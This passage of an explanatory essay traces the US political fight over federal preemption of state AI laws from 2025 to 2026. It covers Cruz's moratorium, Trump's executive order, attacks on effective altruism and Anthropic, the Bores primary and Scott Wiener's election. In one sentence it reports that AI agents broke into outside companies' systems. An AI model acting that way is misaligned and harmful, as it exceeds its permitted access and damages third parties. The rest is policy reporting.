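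Blackburn reached a compromise with Cruz and abandoned it within a day. According to IAPP, she told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy or on AI copies of performers, but that "our states" had acted. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted with the majority once he knew he had lost, so the margin exaggerates how much his party disagreed with him.

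Cruz partly blamed "outside interests" for the moratorium's defeat. MarketBeat reports that he also said China, liberal politicians and "radical left-wing groups" would be pleased. Like the effective-altruism argument, these remarks direct attention to the people behind a position. But they would be an odd description of the donors behind CAIS, and he made them after the moratorium had failed.

### A defence bill and an executive order

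In September 2025, just after publishing a plan for AI legislation, Cruz said the moratorium was "not at all dead" (Whitford, *State AI law moratorium proposal 'not at all dead'*, 2025). But Biometric Update noted that Trump's supporters in Congress were still split over preemption.

In the preemption debate, Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* cited SB 1047 as an example of states acting with "(undue) haste", because it would have made developers liable for harmful uses of AI. Y Combinator had made the same objection in 2024. Regardless of who had sponsored it, the bill was useful to supporters of preemption as a warning of how close one state had come to setting rules for the whole industry.

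In November, Republican leaders in the House considered attaching preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, according to Alvarez (2025) of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so a controversial provision has a better chance inside it than alone. Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) that the new language would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws. Trump supported the effort on social media, writing that investment in AI had made the American economy the "hottest" in the world and that overregulation by the states threatened it.

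Critics of preemption replied that a patchwork of state laws is normal. Companies that sell cars, toys, food and drugs all cope with local rules, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). The comparison works well for products that companies can adapt or label for each state, but less well for a large model, which a developer trains once for the whole country. The strictest state may in effect set the rules for the other 49. This is a serious argument for preemption that doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and Andreessen Horowitz had made a constitutional version of it against SB 1047.

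Congress passed the defence bill without the provision. On December 11, 2025, Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those the department considered too burdensome. In the order, he complained about fifty different regulatory regimes and about states forcing ideological bias into AI models, and cited Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example.

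Colorado's law deals with bias in decisions such as hiring and lending, which SB 1047 did not cover. The effective altruism movement had no special interest in that law, so an argument about the movement's influence would not have helped the administration's case.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, a point the privacy group EPIC has made while contesting each federal move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Trump's order also did not deter the states, which were increasingly regulating AI six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

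### Krishnan, Ball and Sacks

Sriram Krishnan, who had called SB 1047 a projection of old debates about effective altruism, left Andreessen Horowitz and became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. In October 2025 he wrote that AI safety advocates were out of touch and should talk to "people in the real world" who were using and selling AI, as Zeff reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025). He had said much the same on his podcast in 2024. As Zeff describes it, the post was about the advocates' isolation, not their funding.

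Dean Ball, who had written the fullest statement of the effective-altruism argument against SB 1047, joined the White House science office in April 2025, worked on the administration's AI Action Plan and left in August. The plan criticised burdensome state rules but also called for the government to test advanced models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, two of the main subjects of SB 1047. Soon after leaving, Ball praised SB 53, which came from many of the same people as SB 1047 but whose text he liked better. He wrote that the people drafting it had shown restraint and respect for technical reality.

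David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, did more than either of them to bring the argument into the administration. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". He said the company was spreading fear to win laws that would help it and burden startups with paperwork. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fears about AI.

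Martin Casado had trouble naming a "bootlegger" who would profit from SB 1047, but Sacks named Anthropic. Sacks's charge was more plausible in 2025 than it would have been in 2024, because Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 after giving SB 1047 only a lukewarm assessment. Zeff reports that no other major AI company endorsed SB 53 and that OpenAI's policy staff lobbied against it.

But SB 53 exempts small companies from its main duties, so it seems unlikely to burden startups with much paperwork. Dario Amodei made this point in a statement the following week. Zeff, who had heard Clark first give the essay as a speech, thought it sounded sincere. He also noted that a sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't involve making an enemy of the federal government, and Sacks himself complained that Anthropic had consistently acted as a "foe" of the administration.

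That same week, Jason Kwon of OpenAI, who had signed the company's letter against SB 1047, defended its decision to subpoena Encode and other nonprofits. Encode, a sponsor of both SB 1047 and SB 53, had filed a court brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to restructure. Kwon said the criticism from several groups at once had "raised transparency questions about who was funding them". In the subpoenas, OpenAI asked for the groups' communications about Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and for Encode's about SB 53.

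Kwon's 2024 letter contained no known reference to the sponsors' funders, so he is a good example of an opponent who took up questions about money later. By then, OpenAI was looking for evidence of funding from a rival billionaire, rather than from Open Philanthropy, because of a lawsuit about OpenAI's own structure.

Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, said that OpenAI wanted to "silence critics" and that Sacks feared a growing movement to hold AI companies accountable. He denied that Musk was behind the safety groups, many of which criticised Musk's company xAI. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the subpoenas did not "seem great". The accusations changed no law, but several nonprofit leaders feared retaliation and would speak to Zeff only anonymously.

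### The House draft of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as an attempt to put existing federal AI programmes into law and set up a national approach. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). So it would probably have suspended much of SB 53, but states could still have regulated how employers or hospitals used AI.

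The draft offered more in exchange for overriding state laws than the 2025 moratorium had. It required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), while SB 1047 would have required one a year. Less than two years after Newsom's veto, a Republican had proposed a stricter version of one of SB 1047's most disputed requirements, without help from CAIS, in a bill that would have overridden California's AI safety law.

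Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These critics wanted more protection than the draft offered. Their opposition explains its difficulties better than any argument about effective altruists, since such an argument would normally be a reason to support preemption.

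By September the companies' positions had become hard to follow. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief strategist, called the industry's turn to state lawmaking "reverse federalism", and OpenAI had asked California to toughen a law the company had once fought. Yet OpenAI's president was helping to fund a campaign to override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*.

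### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The Trump administration made effective altruism an official target in September 2026. Several AI leaders, including Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had just called for slower AI development after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. Trump rejected the idea and called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", as Scribner reported in Axios. The Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X.

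Forlini's *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the effective altruism movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military, and that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called its ideology "dangerous". Scribner reports that Sacks, who had left the post of AI czar but still advised Trump, said organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that was pushing for stricter regulation that could make the United States less competitive.

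Sacks's phrase closely resembles what Ball and Casado had said about SB 1047, that a few donors had built a network of groups to win regulation. Investigative reporters again looked into funding, as Politico had in 2023. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, traced organisations that warn about AI to backers close to Anthropic.

Later that month a memo on effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The memo said the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". (Some effective altruists think shrimp may be able to suffer.) It listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds among the movement's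 supposed causes, and it mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried.

The memo named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network and called their connections "the Anthropic knot". Some of these connections are real. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to lead Open Philanthropy, the funder that critics of SB 1047 had written about. But Forlini traces the movement to the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who started a pledge to give to effective charities in 2009, twelve years before Anthropic was founded. Both Amodeis have said they are not effective altruists, and Amanda Askell, an early Anthropic employee, said the movement was "not a theme of the organization". Anthropic has a business reason to distance itself from the movement, so these denials are weaker evidence than its record of hiring and funding. Still, none of this shows that Dario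 Amodei founded the movement.

The attacks also came from outside Trump's circle. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy". Members of both parties had also been hostile to the movement in 2024.

The case against SB 1047 had usually included some claim about the bill, such as who had drafted a clause. The 2026 memo was about a movement's character, and reporters do not say that it discussed the text of any law. The administration's campaign as a whole opposed regulation in general and calls for a slowdown. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes officials casting effective altruists as "the enemy". Forlini adds that the officials feared losing ground to China and a fall in the stock market, which investment in AI had lifted. So rivalry with China, the main argument for the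 2025 moratorium, was still a motive behind the new slogan.

Forlini writes that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. That result makes it hard to describe the fear as a small sect's belief. It doesn't show that the campaign backfired, because the campaign was less than two weeks old, one poll can't measure a change, and the news about AI agents breaking into companies could have worried people by itself.

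### The Bores primary

The most expensive test of the argument about money was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, had written the RAISE Act, which requires major AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophes. In 2025, investors and executives set up Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Its donors include Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Stan reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) that the group wants one national framework that overrides state AI rules. It chose Bores as its first major target.

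Groups partly funded by Anthropic then spent heavily to help Bores. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Josh Vlasto, a leader of Leading the Future, said Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were trying to send Bores to Congress. Bores's rivals repeated the charge. One of them, Jack Schlossberg, told him in a debate that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

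Bores answered that he had passed his law first and that AI investors had then pledged $10 million to stop him. The dates support him, because money that arrived for a 2026 campaign can't explain why he wrote a bill in 2025. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the Public First network that supported Bores, denied that the network was Anthropic's tool. He said it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave it $20 million. Carson called the contest "two philosophical movements fighting it out" and said that both had wealthy supporters.

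Carson was more open about this than supporters of SB 1047 had usually been. In 2024 they had stressed the actors, parents and unions in their coalition. Two years later Carson, one of their most important allies, accepted that he represented a movement with rich donors and argued that the other side did too. Leading the Future spoke mainly about a company. The attacks on Bores that Brown and colleagues quote do not name effective altruism.

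Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about 39 percent to 35, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). If the argument changed any result, it was most likely this one, because the margin was small and voters heard the charge often. But Lasher had the support of Nadler, the retiring congressman, and of a PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, which spent $10 million on him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act, and Carson said before the vote, "We win either way." Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also warned against reading the result as a simple victory for the industry's money.

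| Reported spending | Industry groups opposed to stricter rules | Groups in favour of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Bores primary | $8.15 million | $19.26 million |
| All 2026 elections, to late June | $22 million | nearly $28 million |
| All 2026 elections, to November 6 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |

The figures for the primary come from AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a summary of reporting by The Verge. The June totals are from Fortune (2026), which found that AI money had achieved little in 35 elections. The last row is from Gage's *The AI factions* (2026). The second figure in that row includes groups that campaign against the power of technology companies and worry less about catastrophe.

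In 2024, each side said it had less money than the other. In the 2026 elections, supporters of regulation clearly outspent the industry's super PACs, although Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent. Anthropic alone gave $40 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, according to Gage. That is more than three times what Open Philanthropy had given CAIS. Anyone concerned in 2024 about $12 million from one donor could reasonably be more concerned about $40 million from a company that the new rules would cover.

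Leading the Future lost all three competitive general elections it entered. The Democrats Public First backed won and most of the Republicans it backed lost, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. This suggests that party affiliation mattered more than either group's spending.

### Wiener's election to Congress

Scott Wiener ran for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, endorsed another Democrat, city supervisor Connie Chan. Pho reported in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (2026) that both candidates wanted to rein in AI but differed over how, so AI regulation did not divide them the way it had divided Wiener and Pelosi.

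Zhou (2026) reported in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* that Public First Action put another $3 million behind Wiener in October, possibly more than Chan's entire campaign would receive. Critics of the money mostly attacked it from the left. The Phoenix Project, a campaign group, complained in *The Astroturf Network's Choice* that much of Wiener's funding came from local "tech moguls". It called him the technology industry's own candidate, although in 2024 the industry had called him a tool of people who wanted to hold it back.

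Wiener replied that the group backed him for his record as the first American lawmaker to get AI regulation passed, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). He is probably right about the group's reasons, since donors usually look for candidates who already agree with them, and he had introduced SB 1047 more than two years earlier. But his reply doesn't address the worry that he may find it harder to oppose Anthropic now that a group it funds has helped him win. That worry is stronger than Ball's point about Open Philanthropy's grants to housing groups, because it concerns a direct benefit to Wiener.

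Wiener won a tight race in November, and Chan conceded the next day, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*. Ball had asked in 2024 why a man who wanted to represent San Francisco in Congress would alienate the city's most important industry. Part of that industry later supported his campaign. Pho (2026) notes in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* that Wiener joins a Democratic majority that seems ready to regulate AI, but that his influence as a freshman is uncertain.

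Wiener's proposals now go well beyond SB 1047. On December 3, 2026, he said Congress should take "very strong action" in its first 100 days, as Lotz reported in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (2026). He wants to block recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, until strong safeguards exist, which he said might never happen. He would also cap the computing power companies can use for research and training.

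Some opponents of SB 1047 had feared that it was a first step towards stopping AI development, and Wiener's new position gives that fear some support. In 2024 he had rejected even a licence requirement. But by late 2026 the technology had changed a great deal, and the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown. His new position may be a response to those events, so it is not good evidence that he had a hidden plan when he wrote SB 1047.

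### Words, people and results

Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" and the September memo both repeat the 2024 portrayal of AI regulation as the work of a small, well-funded movement, and both name effective altruism. But they came after the main attempts at preemption. The public arguments for the 2025 moratorium, the defence bill and the executive order were about a patchwork of laws, China, economic growth and political bias. A senator or lobbyist could have made the argument about effective altruism in private, but nothing in the reported debates suggests that it was important.

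The people making the argument in the two fights overlap less than the similar language suggests. Two opponents of SB 1047 gained a good deal of influence, Andreessen by paying for the main campaign to override state laws and Krishnan by advising the president on AI. But Andreessen's super PAC attacked Anthropic more than effective altruism, and Ball became friendlier to Wiener's legislation. The loudest critics of effective altruism in September 2026 were Pentagon officials and an unnamed political adviser, none of whom is known to have taken part in the California fight.

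The claim that the argument changed an outcome has the weakest support. Congress rejected preemption twice in 2025, and the states kept passing laws after Trump's order. The charge that Anthropic had bought Bores might have cost him a close primary, but the winner had supported the same law. Wiener won despite similar complaints about money. Attacks on the movement may have made some Republicans less willing to support federal AI safety rules, though according to Curi and Caputo, interest in such rules was growing in both parties by September.

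As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI laws, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain law. The Trump administration still wants preemption, and the new House majority could agree to some form of it in exchange for strong federal rules. Scott Wiener told Mission Local (2026) that "in an ideal world" the country would have federal AI standards. His campaign platform calls for a national regulator and for transparency rules that build on SB 53. But he opposes broad preemption because he thinks states should remain free to try out new laws.
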